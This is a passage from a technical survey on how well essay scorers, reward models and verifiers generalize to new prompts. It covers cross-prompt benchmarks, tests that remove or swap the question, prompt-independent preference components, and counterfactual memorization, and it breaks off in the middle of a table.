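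Ridley and colleagues blamed the way these networks represent words. One ASAP prompt is about computers and another is about censorship in libraries. "I think computers are necessary" and "I believe censorship is useful" may be equally good in their own essays, but a network trained on the first prompt has learned nothing about the vocabulary of the second. The researchers therefore replaced each word with its part of speech, which turns both sentences into pronoun, verb, noun, verb, adjective. They also added general measures of length, readability, sentence complexity and vocabulary variety, along with the shares of positive, negative and neutral sentences. They called the combination the Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer, or PAES.

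| What the scorer used | Average kappa on new prompts |
|---|---|
| Words, in the weaker network | .29 |
| Words, in the stronger network | .44 |
| Parts of speech, in the stronger network | .49 |
| Words and general features, in the stronger network | .59 |
| General features alone, in a simple weighted sum | .64 |
| Parts of speech and general features (PAES) | .69 |

The stronger network did worse using both words and general features than a weighted sum did using only the general features. What the network had learned about words probably hurt its performance on new prompts, as one would expect if it had learned a template.

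The results also show that a scorer can pass without checking whether an argument makes sense, since none of the general features depends on that and together they reached .64. On the two prompts that ask for an argument, the weighted sum did slightly better than PAES, with .82 against .80 and .65 against .63. The part-of-speech features in PAES add little here, because "computers are necessary" and "computers are useless" have the same parts of speech. Only general features, such as the share of negative sentences, could separate the two.

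These test prompts were not completely new to the scorers. Ridley and colleagues scaled each feature separately within each prompt's essays, so a score depended partly on how an essay compared with others on the same prompt. Later work, such as Li and Ng's *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits* (2026), deliberately uses the other essays through transductive learning, in which a scorer adapts to the unmarked essays it is about to grade. That could suit a teacher who collects a class's essays all at once, but the results don't show how such a scorer would handle a single answer to a new question.

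Progress on ASAP has been slow since then. In *Towards Prompt Generalization*, Do, Park and colleagues (2025) compared cross-prompt scorers on the overall mark. PAES had a kappa of .657, a 2021 successor .670, and the best later system .674. Agreement on marks for particular qualities improved more. For spelling and punctuation, kappa rose from .36 with PAES to .47 with the best version of their own scorer, which also reads a grammatically corrected copy of each essay. In *MAPLE*, Albatarni, Bashendy and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer to adapt across prompts. They reported beating strong baselines by 8.5 points of kappa on one English dataset and 3 on an Arabic one, but on ASAP only some of the marks for particular qualities improved. They pointed out that ASAP's prompts use different score ranges, from 0–3 to 0–60.

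Simple features have also performed well compared with neural networks on a larger dataset. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, tested nine methods on 20,626 argumentative essays answering 12 prompts. Among the four cross-prompt methods, the simpler ones with hand-made features often beat the neural networks. The five prompt-specific methods outperformed the cross-prompt ones by 18% to 26%, depending on the measure. The researchers tested one set of methods on familiar prompts and a different set on new ones, so this gap does not isolate the effect of a new prompt.

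### Language models as essay scorers

A scorer built on a modern language model draws on much more than a few hundred marked essays. *Activations as Features* (2025) reports that even a simple linear scorer, fitted to a language model's activations, does well on essays written for new prompts. The model already represents something that correlates with essay quality, which could be sound reasoning or fluent prose.

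*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a scorer on prompts that were not in its fine-tuning data. The scorer was a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, fine-tuned on 480 essays, half on a prompt about cooperating with others and half on one about choosing subjects to study. It then scored TOEFL11, a collection of 12,100 essays on eight other prompts by people with 11 different first languages.

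The scores fell in the same band as the official ones (low, medium or high) for 78% of the essays. Calling every essay "medium" would have been right for 54%. Quadratic weighted kappa was .70. Agreement was stable across the eight prompts and no better for prompts on subjects close to those of the training prompts, which is evidence against the scorer having learned a template.

An earlier test of the same setup, on new essays for the two training prompts, gave a kappa of .83, but it used a finer scale, so that figure is not comparable with the .70. A 2025 study by Liu, Lu and Qi, which Gayed cites, offers a closer comparison. They fine-tuned GPT models on 3,192 TOEFL11 essays, tested them on other essays for the same eight prompts, and reached .81 on the same three bands. Their models had over six times as much training data and a different starting point, so familiar prompts may explain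 only part of the difference between .81 and .70.

Gayed also found that, within every band, the model gave higher scores to essays by speakers of European languages than to essays by speakers of East Asian languages. A comparison of seen and unseen prompts would miss a bias like this if it were equally strong on both. Some of the difference may reflect essay quality, because TOEFL11 doesn't include the exact marks and one group's essays could be nearer the top of a band.

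Agreement can also vary widely when a scorer has had no marked answers to learn from. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three language models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, using grading instructions but no marked examples. The best kappa was .62 at Cambridge, .42 at Nottingham and .35 at Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers had not trained the models on any of the assignments, but if one university's assignments had been the "seen" set and another's the "unseen" set, the gap would have looked like strong evidence of template learning.

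All three models' marks clustered toward the middle of the 100-point scale. Their averaged mark was about 12 points too high for work that people had marked below 50, and about 12 points too low for first-class work. The averaged mark was also significantly related to 20 of 33 surface features of the writing, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, while the human marks were related to only five. Averaging three models' marks removes some noise, which makes such relationships easier to detect, so this difference is probably somewhat exaggerated.

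### Reward models: RewardBench 2 and RMGAP

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, so the language model inside a scorer is unlikely to have been trained on them. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench, which reused prompts from public benchmarks.

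Reward models may score lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench for reasons other than unfamiliar prompts. RewardBench asks a model to choose between two answers, while most of RewardBench 2 asks it to pick the one correct answer out of four. If a model ranks the correct answer above any single wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it ranks the correct answer above all three wrong ones with probability $0.9^3 = 0.73$, a drop of 17 points with no change in the prompts. Real errors tend to occur together, which would make the drop smaller, but RewardBench 2 also has new tasks that could lower scores, such as checking whether an answer avoids the letter "u". Malik and colleagues' overlap check compared their prompts with twenty benchmarks for language models, not with the reward models' training data, so it can't rule out that the models had seen the prompts.

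Scores on the two benchmarks were closely correlated among reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves. The correlation was weaker among models from other developers, and the researchers suggested that some of those developers may have tuned their models to the older benchmark.

They also tested how well reward models guide training on prompts unlike their own, using them to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Nine reasonably accurate reward models whose training data included the PPO prompts raised the language model's average benchmark score from 54.1 to between 59.5 and 60.7. Two others, trained on a different collection, raised it only to 57.0 and 58.5, although they had scored higher on RewardBench 2 than seven of the nine. But there were only two such models, and the collections differed in their answers as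 well as their prompts, so the prompts may not explain the gap. One collection included answers written by the language model that PPO was training.

Zhou and Li (2026) tested in *RMGAP* whether reward models respond to preferences stated in the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, and then a prompt to suit each answer. In a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", a short, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one goes with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

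Each answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a scorer can't do well by favouring answers that look good in general. A scorer that ignored the prompt would rank the answers the same way every time, so it would get exactly 50% of the pairs and 25% of the four-way choices right. The best scores among the 24 systems were 70% on pairs and 49% on four-way choices. The systems with these scores were clearly using the prompt, but they often failed to pick the answer that suited it.

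Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had the best pair accuracy, ranked the four answers identically under all three wordings in 58% of cases. A much larger general model that ranked all four answers at once had almost the same accuracy, but its rankings were identical in only 16% of cases. Consistency alone doesn't make a scorer good, because a scorer whose rankings didn't depend on the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

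Zhou and Li built RMGAP by rewriting questions from public benchmarks, so it isn't a clean test of new prompts. It also doesn't test reasoning, because they kept only correct answers to the mathematics and coding questions. A scorer could do well by matching a formal request to a formal answer.

### Other reasons for a drop

New prompts may simply be harder. A developer who can retrain the scorer can control for this by dividing the prompts into two sets, A and B, and training one scorer on each with the same amount of data. Both scorers then grade the same held-out answers to both sets. The results might look like this:

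| | Accuracy on set A | Accuracy on set B |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer trained on A | 84% | 74% |
| Scorer trained on B | 80% | 79% |

The scorer trained on A scores 84 on A and 74 on the new prompts in B, a drop of 10 points. The scorer trained on B scores 80 on A and 79 on B. Training on a set's own prompts therefore adds 4 points on A and 5 on B, an average of 4.5. The other 5.5 points of the drop arise because B is harder.

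Many developers use a reward model or AI judge that they cannot retrain. They can instead sort the answers into groups $g$, by difficulty or by human mark, and split the gap in average error between test sets $A$ and $B$ into two parts:

$$E_A - E_B = \sum_g (p_{A,g}-p_{B,g})\,\frac{e_{A,g}+e_{B,g}}{2} \;+\; \sum_g (e_{A,g}-e_{B,g})\,\frac{p_{A,g}+p_{B,g}}{2}$$

Here $p$ is the share of a test set's answers in a group, and $e$ is the average error within that group. The first sum is the part of the gap that comes from a different mix of answers. The second is the part that remains between answers of the same level. Corsi and colleagues used a similar decomposition on the 3.1-point difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The mix of grades explained 12% of it. The other 88% could have come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking, but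 they could not separate these with their data.

Different marking standards can lower kappa even when the scorer ranks every answer correctly. Suppose the raters on a new prompt are strict and mark four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the scorer gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6. The two rankings match, but kappa is only .71. In a milder case, Corsi and colleagues found that adding 3.9 points to every mark from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised its kappa from .39 to .46. A developer can check for such shifts by reporting a rank correlation next to kappa and measuring how well two human raters agree on each set of prompts. For preference pairs, the same people can relabel a sample from both sets.

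New prompts often come with answers from newer language models, whose mistakes can be harder to spot. Having the same models answer both the old and the new prompts removes this difference. The type of writing also matters, because a new prompt may call for one the scorer has rarely seen. In the comparison by Do and colleagues, one of ASAP's two story prompts was the hardest for every scorer from PAES onward. When it was the test prompt, the only stories in the training data were the 723 essays on the other story prompt.

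### How many prompts a test needs

Pairs that share a prompt are not independent pieces of evidence. If a scorer misunderstands a question, it is likely to misjudge many of the answers to it. Statisticians account for this with the design effect, which says how many times larger the variance is than it would be for independent pairs. With $m$ pairs per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between results on the same prompt,

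$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Take a test with 2,000 pairs, 20 for each of 100 prompts, and a within-prompt correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the test is worth only 2,000 / 4.8, or about 417, independent pairs. If the scorer's accuracy is 80%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{417}} \approx 0.020$$

or about 2.0 percentage points. Treating all 2,000 pairs as independent would give 0.9 points. If the developer compares two separate sets of this size, one seen and one unseen, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, and chance alone could easily produce a drop of 5 points. The design with two scorers usually needs less data, because both scorers face the same prompts and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

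Collecting more answers to the same prompts hardly reduces the standard error. Even with unlimited pairs for each of the 100 prompts, the test would be no more precise than one with 100 / 0.2 = 500 independent pairs, and the standard error would stay near 1.8 points. Spreading the original 2,000 pairs over 400 prompts, five for each, would lower it to 1.2 points.

By this standard, ASAP's eight prompts are very few. PAES's kappa ranged from .63 to .80 across them, so its average has a standard error of about .02, but its kappa on a ninth prompt is hard to predict. Researchers who estimate uncertainty by resampling their data should resample whole prompts rather than single answers. Corsi and colleagues resampled individual pieces of student work, but the 761 pieces answered only 87 different tasks, so their margins of error may be too narrow.

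## Removing or swapping the question

A cross-prompt test only works if the developer knows which prompts were in the scorer's training data. Developers who use someone else's reward model or AI judge often don't know this, but they can still remove or swap the question while keeping the answer identical, so that any change in score comes from the question. In a 2025 study, several reward models chose solutions to mathematics problems almost as well without the question as with it. Most of them did much worse with a wrong question, so the question did affect their scores.

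### Four versions of the question

Take the answer "3 × 6 = 18" to the question about the area of a 3 by 6 metre rectangle. A developer can score it in four ways:

- with its own question
- with no question, or with a neutral instruction such as "Please respond"
- with another question, such as why wildflowers have bright petals
- with the original question but new numbers, such as a rectangle 4 metres wide

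A scorer that checks answers against the question should score this answer high with its own question and low with the question about wildflowers or the one about the wider rectangle.

A scorer that checks carefully should keep part of its accuracy when the question is removed, and how much it keeps depends on the kind of mistakes in the answers. It can still detect the mistake in "3 × 6 = 16". But "3 + 6 + 3 + 6 = 18" correctly calculates the perimeter of the rectangle, and it is a wrong answer only because the question asks for something else.

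Accuracy without the question is called the answer-only baseline. The quick way to measure it is to delete the prompt from a trained scorer's input. The scorer may never have been trained on such inputs, so a low result could come from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing information. A slower way is to train a second scorer on the same labels with only the answers, which measures how well the answers alone predict the labels. If the second scorer picks the better answer in 75% of pairs, then 78% for the ordinary scorer is weak evidence that the question matters. Zhou and Li designed RMGAP so that this baseline is exactly 50%.

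To compare scorers, it helps to calculate how much of the benefit of using a scorer survives without the question:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{A_{\text{none}}-A_0}{A_{\text{own}}-A_0}$$

$A_{\text{own}}$ is the accuracy with the right question, $A_{\text{none}}$ is the accuracy with no question, and $A_0$ is the accuracy without a scorer. For preference pairs, $A_0$ is 50%. For best-of-N, it is the accuracy of the model that writes the answers.

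### Choosing solutions without the question

Xu and colleagues ran these tests on four open reward models. Two were process reward models from the Skywork family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two were Llama models with 8 billion parameters, one an outcome reward model and one a process reward model. For the process reward models, they used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. The questions came from five mathematics collections, ranging from school-level problems in GSM8K to competition problems in OlympiadBench.

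The researchers first measured how much each change moved the smaller Skywork model's scores, using 32 solutions per question. Deleting the question generally moved them least. Attaching a different question moved them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones moved them most, especially on GSM8K. Cutting the solutions down to their final answers moved the scores more than deleting the question or half of the steps.

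These results show how much the scores changed, not whether the scorer got worse. Random numbers make most of the old solutions wrong, so a scorer that checks the work should change its scores a lot. A bare final answer also differs from the full solutions that developers use to train process reward models.

Best-of-N is a clearer measure because it counts how often the chosen solution is right. The Llama reward models each chose among 8 solutions written by a small Llama model, and the Skywork models chose among 16 written by a stronger mathematics model. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over four benchmarks.

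| What the reward model saw | Llama outcome | Llama process | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 24.8 | 24.8 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Question and solution | 35.2 | 33.0 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| Solution without the question | 32.2 | 31.1 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| Solution with a wrong question | 24.0 | 23.2 | 65.4 | 64.7 |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2 | 30.8 | 65.5 | 66.4 |
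| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6 | 29.7 | 64.6 | 64.5 |

The Llama outcome model raised accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 points without it, keeping about 71% of the gain. The smaller Skywork model raised accuracy by 2.1 points with the question and 1.7 points without it, keeping about 81%.

The Skywork percentage is much less certain because it is one small number divided by another. The same model kept 50% of the gain when choosing among 4 solutions and 89% when choosing among 8. Some individual results were even better without the question. On Minerva Math, for example, the larger Skywork model scored 41.9% without it and 39.3% with it. The Llama results are more informative because those models had more room to improve the results.

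The Llama outcome model's average also hides a difference between benchmarks. Without the question, the model kept about 80% of its gain on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but only about 40% on OlympiadBench. The question may matter more when the problems are hard, but the whole gain on OlympiadBench was less than five points.

### Does this mean that reward models don't check?

Xu and colleagues concluded that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that people overstate how much these models understand the problem. The results also allow a less dramatic explanation, which is that solutions often restate the question. For example, a solution might begin "The rectangle is 3 metres wide and 6 metres long, so its area is...", which contains everything a scorer needs to check the rest. Even a terse solution includes the question's numbers. Many wrong solutions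 also contain mistakes that are visible without the question, such as bad arithmetic or a step that contradicts an earlier one.

The Llama models lost their entire gain when given a wrong question, which is also evidence against the idea that they ignored the question. A scorer that ignored it would choose the same solutions whichever question it was given. A careful checker would lose its gain, because every solution is wrong for the question attached to it and there is no good reason to prefer one over another.

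For the Llama outcome model, the steps also mattered no more than the question. It scored 32.2% without the question, 32.2% without the first half of the solution, and 32.6% without the second half. The steps did matter more for the Skywork models, which lost nearly all of their gain without the second half of the solution. But that half normally includes the final answer, and correct solutions are much harder to choose without it.

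The smaller Skywork model fits the researchers' explanation best. It kept about half of its gain with a wrong question, and its scores moved less with an unrelated question than with changed numbers. A checker should reject the solution in both cases. This model may have compared the numbers when the question resembled the solution, and judged the solution by itself when it didn't. The evidence is weak, since half of the model's gain is only one point of accuracy.

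The study therefore shows that a reward model can be useful without the question. It doesn't show that the model fails to check solutions when the question is included, or how the model judges a solution without the question. The model might redo the arithmetic or recognize what good solutions usually look like. Planting mistakes in solutions is a more direct way to find out.

In other cases, removing the question does little harm because the grader can compare the answer with a reference answer instead. In *Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025), a small Llama model graded 330 answers to questions about companies' climate reports as correct, incomplete or incorrect, always with an expert's reference answer. It gave the same grade as a human annotator on 179 answers with the question and 165 without it. If "correct" and "incomplete" count as one grade, the figures are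 280 and 272. These differences are small enough that chance may explain part of them. A stronger grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with the annotators on 227 answers with the question, but the researchers did not test it without the question.

### The part of a preference that does not depend on the prompt

Developers can test how much the reward gap in a preference pair depends on the prompt by changing the prompt and keeping the answers. Mao and colleagues tested the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B this way on two of its training datasets, replacing each prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The reward gaps stayed centred near their original values, so the model usually preferred the same answer by a similar amount even when neither answer fitted the prompt.

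The scores themselves may still have changed, because changes that both answers share cancel out of the gap, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out in *Poolwise* (2026). If two answers score 4 and 2 with the right prompt and −3 and −5 with a wrong one, the mismatch has lowered both scores by 7, but the gap is still 2. A stable gap shows only that the prompt has little effect on which of the two answers the model scores higher.

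Mao and colleagues split each gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a constant $d$ that does not. For answers $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) = \Delta r_{\text{related}}(x,y_1,y_2) + d(y_1,y_2)$$

Many values of $d$ would satisfy this equation, because any increase in $d$ can be offset by a decrease in the other part. To settle on one, the researchers require that the prompt-related part favour neither answer on average. If $w_k$ is the weight of prompt $x_k$ and the weights add up to 1, then $d$ must satisfy

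$$\sum_k w_k\,\sigma\big(\Delta r(x_k,y_1,y_2)-d\big) = \frac{1}{2}$$

The function $\sigma$ from the Bradley-Terry model turns a gap into the probability of preferring the first answer. The prompt-free part of the gap is therefore the amount to subtract so that, averaged over many prompts, the model is equally likely to prefer either answer.

The researchers derive this condition from information theory. They want the prompt-related preference to carry no information about which answer the model prefers in general, and to be as informative as possible otherwise. Setting the average to one half achieves both. For every pair of answers, the prompt-related part then favours each answer with probability one half across prompts, so knowing the model's general preference does not change those odds. A choice between two answers also has the highest possible entropy, one bit, when both are equally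 likely. The researchers prove that this is the best solution under their conditions.

There is exactly one such $d$. Raising $d$ lowers every term in the sum, so the sum falls steadily from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and crosses one half once. Binary search can easily find this point. If the rewards lie between −5 and 5, the gap lies between −10 and 10, and the search starts in the middle, at $d = 0$. If the sum is above one half, $d$ is too small, and the search continues in the upper half of the range. Otherwise it continues in the lower half. Eleven steps narrow the range to less than 0.01. The reward model only has to score each answer once with each prompt, because the search reuses the same scores.

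A simpler method would be to average each answer's reward over many prompts and compare the averages. Mao and colleagues give an extreme example of how this can fail. One answer gets a reward of a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while the other gets 0 on those prompts and 1 on the rest. The first answer averages 1,000 and the second averages 0.999, although the second is better on 99.9% of prompts. With the sigmoid condition, a single prompt can't contribute more than its own weight, so $d$ is about −1.00, which favours the second answer.

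### Two worked pairs

Suppose a reward model compares "3 × 6 = 18" with two wrong answers to the rectangle question. One, "3 × 6 = 16", contains a multiplication error. The other, "3 + 6 + 3 + 6 = 18", uses the wrong method. The reward gap is 2.0 in both cases. The developer then measures the gaps again with four unrelated prompts, weighting them equally.

| Wrong answer | Gap with the true prompt | Gaps with four other prompts | Prompt-free part | Prompt-related part |
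|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 6 = 16 | 2.0 | 1.8, 1.7, 1.9, 1.6 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 + 6 + 3 + 6 = 18 | 2.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2 | 0 | 2.0 |

The gaps are symmetric around 1.75 in the top row and around 0 in the bottom row. If $d$ is 1.75, each top-row prompt with a gap above 1.75 cancels one with a gap the same distance below it, so the top row's average is exactly one half.

An ordinary accuracy test would score these two pairs the same, since the model prefers the right answer by 2.0 in both. The split shows that the model relied on the question to reject the wrong method but hardly used it to reject the multiplication error. Neither result is a fault. A good checker should mark down "3 × 6 = 16" whatever the question is, because the arithmetic is wrong. A large prompt-free part would be more worrying for the pair with the wrong method, because only the question shows which of those answers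 is right.

The result also depends on how much weight the true prompt gets. In principle, Mao and colleagues weight each prompt by how likely it is to have produced the two answers. If a language model wrote the answers and the developer has access to it, the developer can calculate this from the model's probabilities for each successive token. Otherwise, the researchers give the true prompt a fixed weight $p$ and divide the rest equally among the other prompts. They always include the true prompt, whereas the example above leaves it out. Including it changes the prompt-free part as follows:

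| Weight of the true prompt | 3 × 6 = 16 | 3 + 6 + 3 + 6 = 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 0.2 (the same as each other prompt) | 1.80 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With a weight of 1 on the true prompt, the whole gap counts as prompt-free, even if the preference disappears on every other prompt. Mao and colleagues describe this as a pessimistic estimate, since it includes no other prompts that could reveal that the model's preference depends on the question. The exact weights can give nearly the same result. A language model is extremely unlikely to write about a rectangle in reply to a question about wildflowers, so almost all of the weight may fall on the true prompt. A developer who uses the split as a test should try several sets of weights and report them.

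To test whether $d$ captures real habits, Mao and colleagues trained a small reward model on data in which people had preferred the longer answer in 80% of pairs. During ordinary training, $d$ rose quickly for pairs with a longer preferred answer and fell for the others, as it should if the model was learning to reward length. In another experiment, they took half of the pairs in a dataset and added a copy of each. The copy's prompt also asked for the longest or the shortest possible answer, whichever made the originally rejected answer the better one. A model that used the prompt could learn both versions, but the prompt-free part came to dominate and favoured the answers that people had originally rejected. The model's average score on RewardBench was 46.4, compared with 52.0 after training on the original pairs alone. The researchers later used $d$ to choose which pairs to train on.

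The split assumes that the two parts are added together. A model might instead multiply them, for instance by giving extra credit for length only when an answer is relevant. The researchers simulated such a case and found that $d$ still tended to be higher when the preferred answer was longer, but it was no longer exact. They did not apply the method to judges that see both answers at once, because the order of the answers can change which one such judges prefer.

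### Newer reward models and a verifier

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much an answer's score falls when they pair it with the wrong prompt. They used the validation set of HelpSteer2, a collection of chat prompts with rated answers, and scored each answer with its own prompt and with four others chosen at random. They also had a language model write three related prompts for each original, on the same subject but asking for something else. The table gives the average fall, measured in standard deviations of the original scores, and how often an answer scored higher with its own prompt than with any of the four random ones, which would happen 20% of the time by chance.

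| Reward model | Fall with a random prompt | Own prompt scored highest | Fall with a related prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 99% | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 98% | 2.55 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 1.09 | 88% | 1.08 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 99% | 1.90 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 99% | 2.16 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 94% | 1.77 |

All six models clearly used the prompt, and they responded to more than its subject, since related prompts also lowered the scores. But detecting that an answer belongs to another prompt is fairly easy. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did so 99% of the time in this test, but in RMGAP it picked the answer that suited the prompt in only 70% of pairs.

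In one control, the researchers reworded the prompts without changing what they asked for. This accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variation in the scores, so the models were not reacting to every change in wording. In the other, they replaced each answer with a polite reply that would fit any prompt. The original prompt then beat the four random ones about 20% of the time, as expected by chance, so the original prompts alone did not attract higher scores. With the related prompts, however, two of the six models still favoured the original prompt more often than chance, so part of their fall in the last column is unrelated to the answer.

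Formatting errors can make this test misleading. Most of these models use a special marker at the end of the input. For four of those five models, leaving it out reduced the fall in score from random prompts by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations. A developer who forgot the marker could wrongly conclude that a model hardly uses the prompt.

Accuracy on preference pairs is a poor substitute for testing with a wrong prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model with three different losses on the same data. All three versions had between 74.5% and 75.3% accuracy on held-out pairs, but a wrong prompt lowered their scores by an average of 1.95 to 2.76 standard deviations, depending on the loss. A larger fall doesn't make a scorer better at everything, though. When the researchers used nine scorers to select good answers from a large pool, the one whose scores fell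 most did not select the best set.

The question may also matter more for comparing answers to different prompts than for choosing among answers to one prompt. On the original HelpSteer dataset, the models' average score for each prompt correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same neutral instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The tests by Xu and colleagues could not have shown this, because best-of-N only compares solutions to the same question.

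*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) reports a similar test on a verifier, a language model trained to judge whether a formal encoding, which a solver program can process, correctly represents a problem stated in words. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct encoding scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scoring would give 0.5.

| What the verifier saw | AUROC |
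|---|---|
| Problem and encoding | 0.960 |
| Encoding only | 0.781 |
| Problem only | 0.521 |
| Encoding with a wrong problem | 0.532 or 0.576, depending on how the researchers chose the problem |

Without the problem, the verifier kept about 61% of its advantage over chance, which is surprisingly high because the task is to compare the encoding with the problem. Presumably, faulty encodings often look faulty by themselves. Swapping in a wrong problem removed almost all of the advantage, as a wrong question did for the Llama reward models. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* takes this as evidence that the verifier compares the two texts.

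When given only the problem and no encoding, the base verifier still reached 0.751, while the final verifier was close to chance. This rules out another shortcut for the final verifier, learning which problems tend to have good encodings. Developers can run the same control on any scorer evaluated across many questions.

### What each route predicts

These tests are best at identifying a scorer that rewards attractive features regardless of the question, and less good at telling the other three routes apart.

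| Route | No question | Unrelated question | Same question with new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the steps | Still catches mistakes within the answer, but misses correct answers to a different question | Gives all the answers low scores | Gives the old answer a low score |
| Matching an answer template | Changes little if the answer alone is enough to recognize the template | Changes little, unless the scorer uses the question to select the template | Changes little |
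| Rewarding generally attractive features | Changes little | Changes little | Changes little |
| Recalling the known result | Changes little if the solution is enough to identify the problem | Gives the answer a low score | Gives the old answer a low score, unless it mistakes the question for the old one |

A scorer whose scores never change with the question is not checking answers against it, but one whose scores do change may only be matching words or numbers between the question and the answer. Matching words would be enough to detect that a calculation has nothing to do with wildflowers, and matching numbers would be enough to detect that the rectangle is now 4 metres wide.

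Developers can make these shortcuts less useful by changing only the quantity they ask for. If they ask for the perimeter of the same 3 by 6 metre rectangle instead of its area, "3 + 6 + 3 + 6 = 18" becomes right and "3 × 6 = 18" becomes wrong. A scorer that checks the method should reverse its preference. Remembering the result doesn't help, because both answers end in 18.

A scorer could still pass by using one memorized template for areas and another for perimeters. The developer should also use less familiar tasks, and change the numbers in the question and answer together. If the rectangle's width changes from 3 metres to 4, "4 × 6 = 24" should score about as well as "3 × 6 = 18" did for the original. If the correct new answer scores much lower, the scorer probably depends on having seen the old one.

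## Measuring which training examples were memorized

Removing or swapping the question shows what a score depends on, but not how the scorer came to depend on it. A reward model may score "3 × 6 = 18" above a wrong answer because it learned something general about areas, or because its training data contained that exact pair of answers. A developer who can retrain the model can leave the pair out and check whether the model still scores the correct answer higher.

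### Training with and without a pair

Researchers call this measure counterfactual memorization. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted it from earlier work on classifiers, and Verhoeven and colleagues applied it to reward models. For preference pair $i$, let $p_i = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice. Then

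$$\text{CM}(i) = \mathbb{E}\big[p_i \mid i \in S\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_i \mid i \notin S\big]$$

where $S$ is a random subset of the data, and the averages run over many subsets and over the randomness of training. Three pairs might come out like this:

| Pair in training | Pair left out | Difference | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | The model memorized the pair |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 | The model learned to rank it from other pairs |
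| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | The model did not learn it |

In the last row, the model still prefers the rejected answer after training on the pair, perhaps because the label is a mistake. The last two rows have almost the same difference but opposite meanings, so a developer needs to look at both probabilities, which Verhoeven and colleagues plot against each other.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. For each document, they compared the models trained on it with the others, so the same 400 models served for every document. Comparing only two models that differ in a single training pair would not work well, because random variation between training runs usually outweighs the effect of one example. Separate groups of only 96 models produced nearly the same ranking of documents by memorization.

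Text with many near-copies also scored low, because a model trained without one copy still learns the pattern from the others. News items announcing new stock options, which differed only in the company and the prices, scored about 0.04, while a report of one particular event scored 0.28.

The measure would also miss an answer template, for the same reason. Suppose there are 20 preference pairs on the rectangle question and each subset contains half of the data. A subset that lacks one of these pairs has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of lacking the other 19 too. The model would nearly always learn the template from the remaining pairs, so each pair would look like the second row of the table.

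To detect templates, a developer has to leave out all the pairs for a prompt together. The cross-prompt design with two scorers does this on a large scale.

### Memorization in two chat datasets

Verhoeven and colleagues used two conversation datasets in which people rated chatbot answers to their own messages. PRISM has about 1,400 users and 57,900 preference pairs, with answers from 21 language models. From Community Alignment, they used an English subset with about 770 users and 137,000 pairs, in which all the answers came from a single model.

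They trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, on 25 subsets of each dataset. They left each pair out of five subsets, and removed all of a user's pairs together so that a model could not learn that person's tastes from their other ratings.

To find out what the models had memorized, the researchers described each pair by the differences between its two answers. They used 84 automatically measured features, such as length, sentiment and whether the answer refused the request, along with the datasets' own records about users and models. Small neural networks then predicted the two probabilities and their difference from these features. Shapley values divide each prediction among the features:

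$$\hat{y}_i = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_{ij}$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the average prediction and $\phi_{ij}$ is the amount that feature $j$ adds or subtracts for pair $i$. The networks explained 56% of the variation in the first probability on PRISM, 52% in the second and 39% in the difference. On Community the figures were 63%, 38% and 33%.

The table shows the average size of the contributions from some groups of features. A separate network produced each column, so a dataset's third column is not its first minus its second.

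| Features | PRISM: in training | PRISM: left out | PRISM: difference | Community: in training | Community: left out | Community: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
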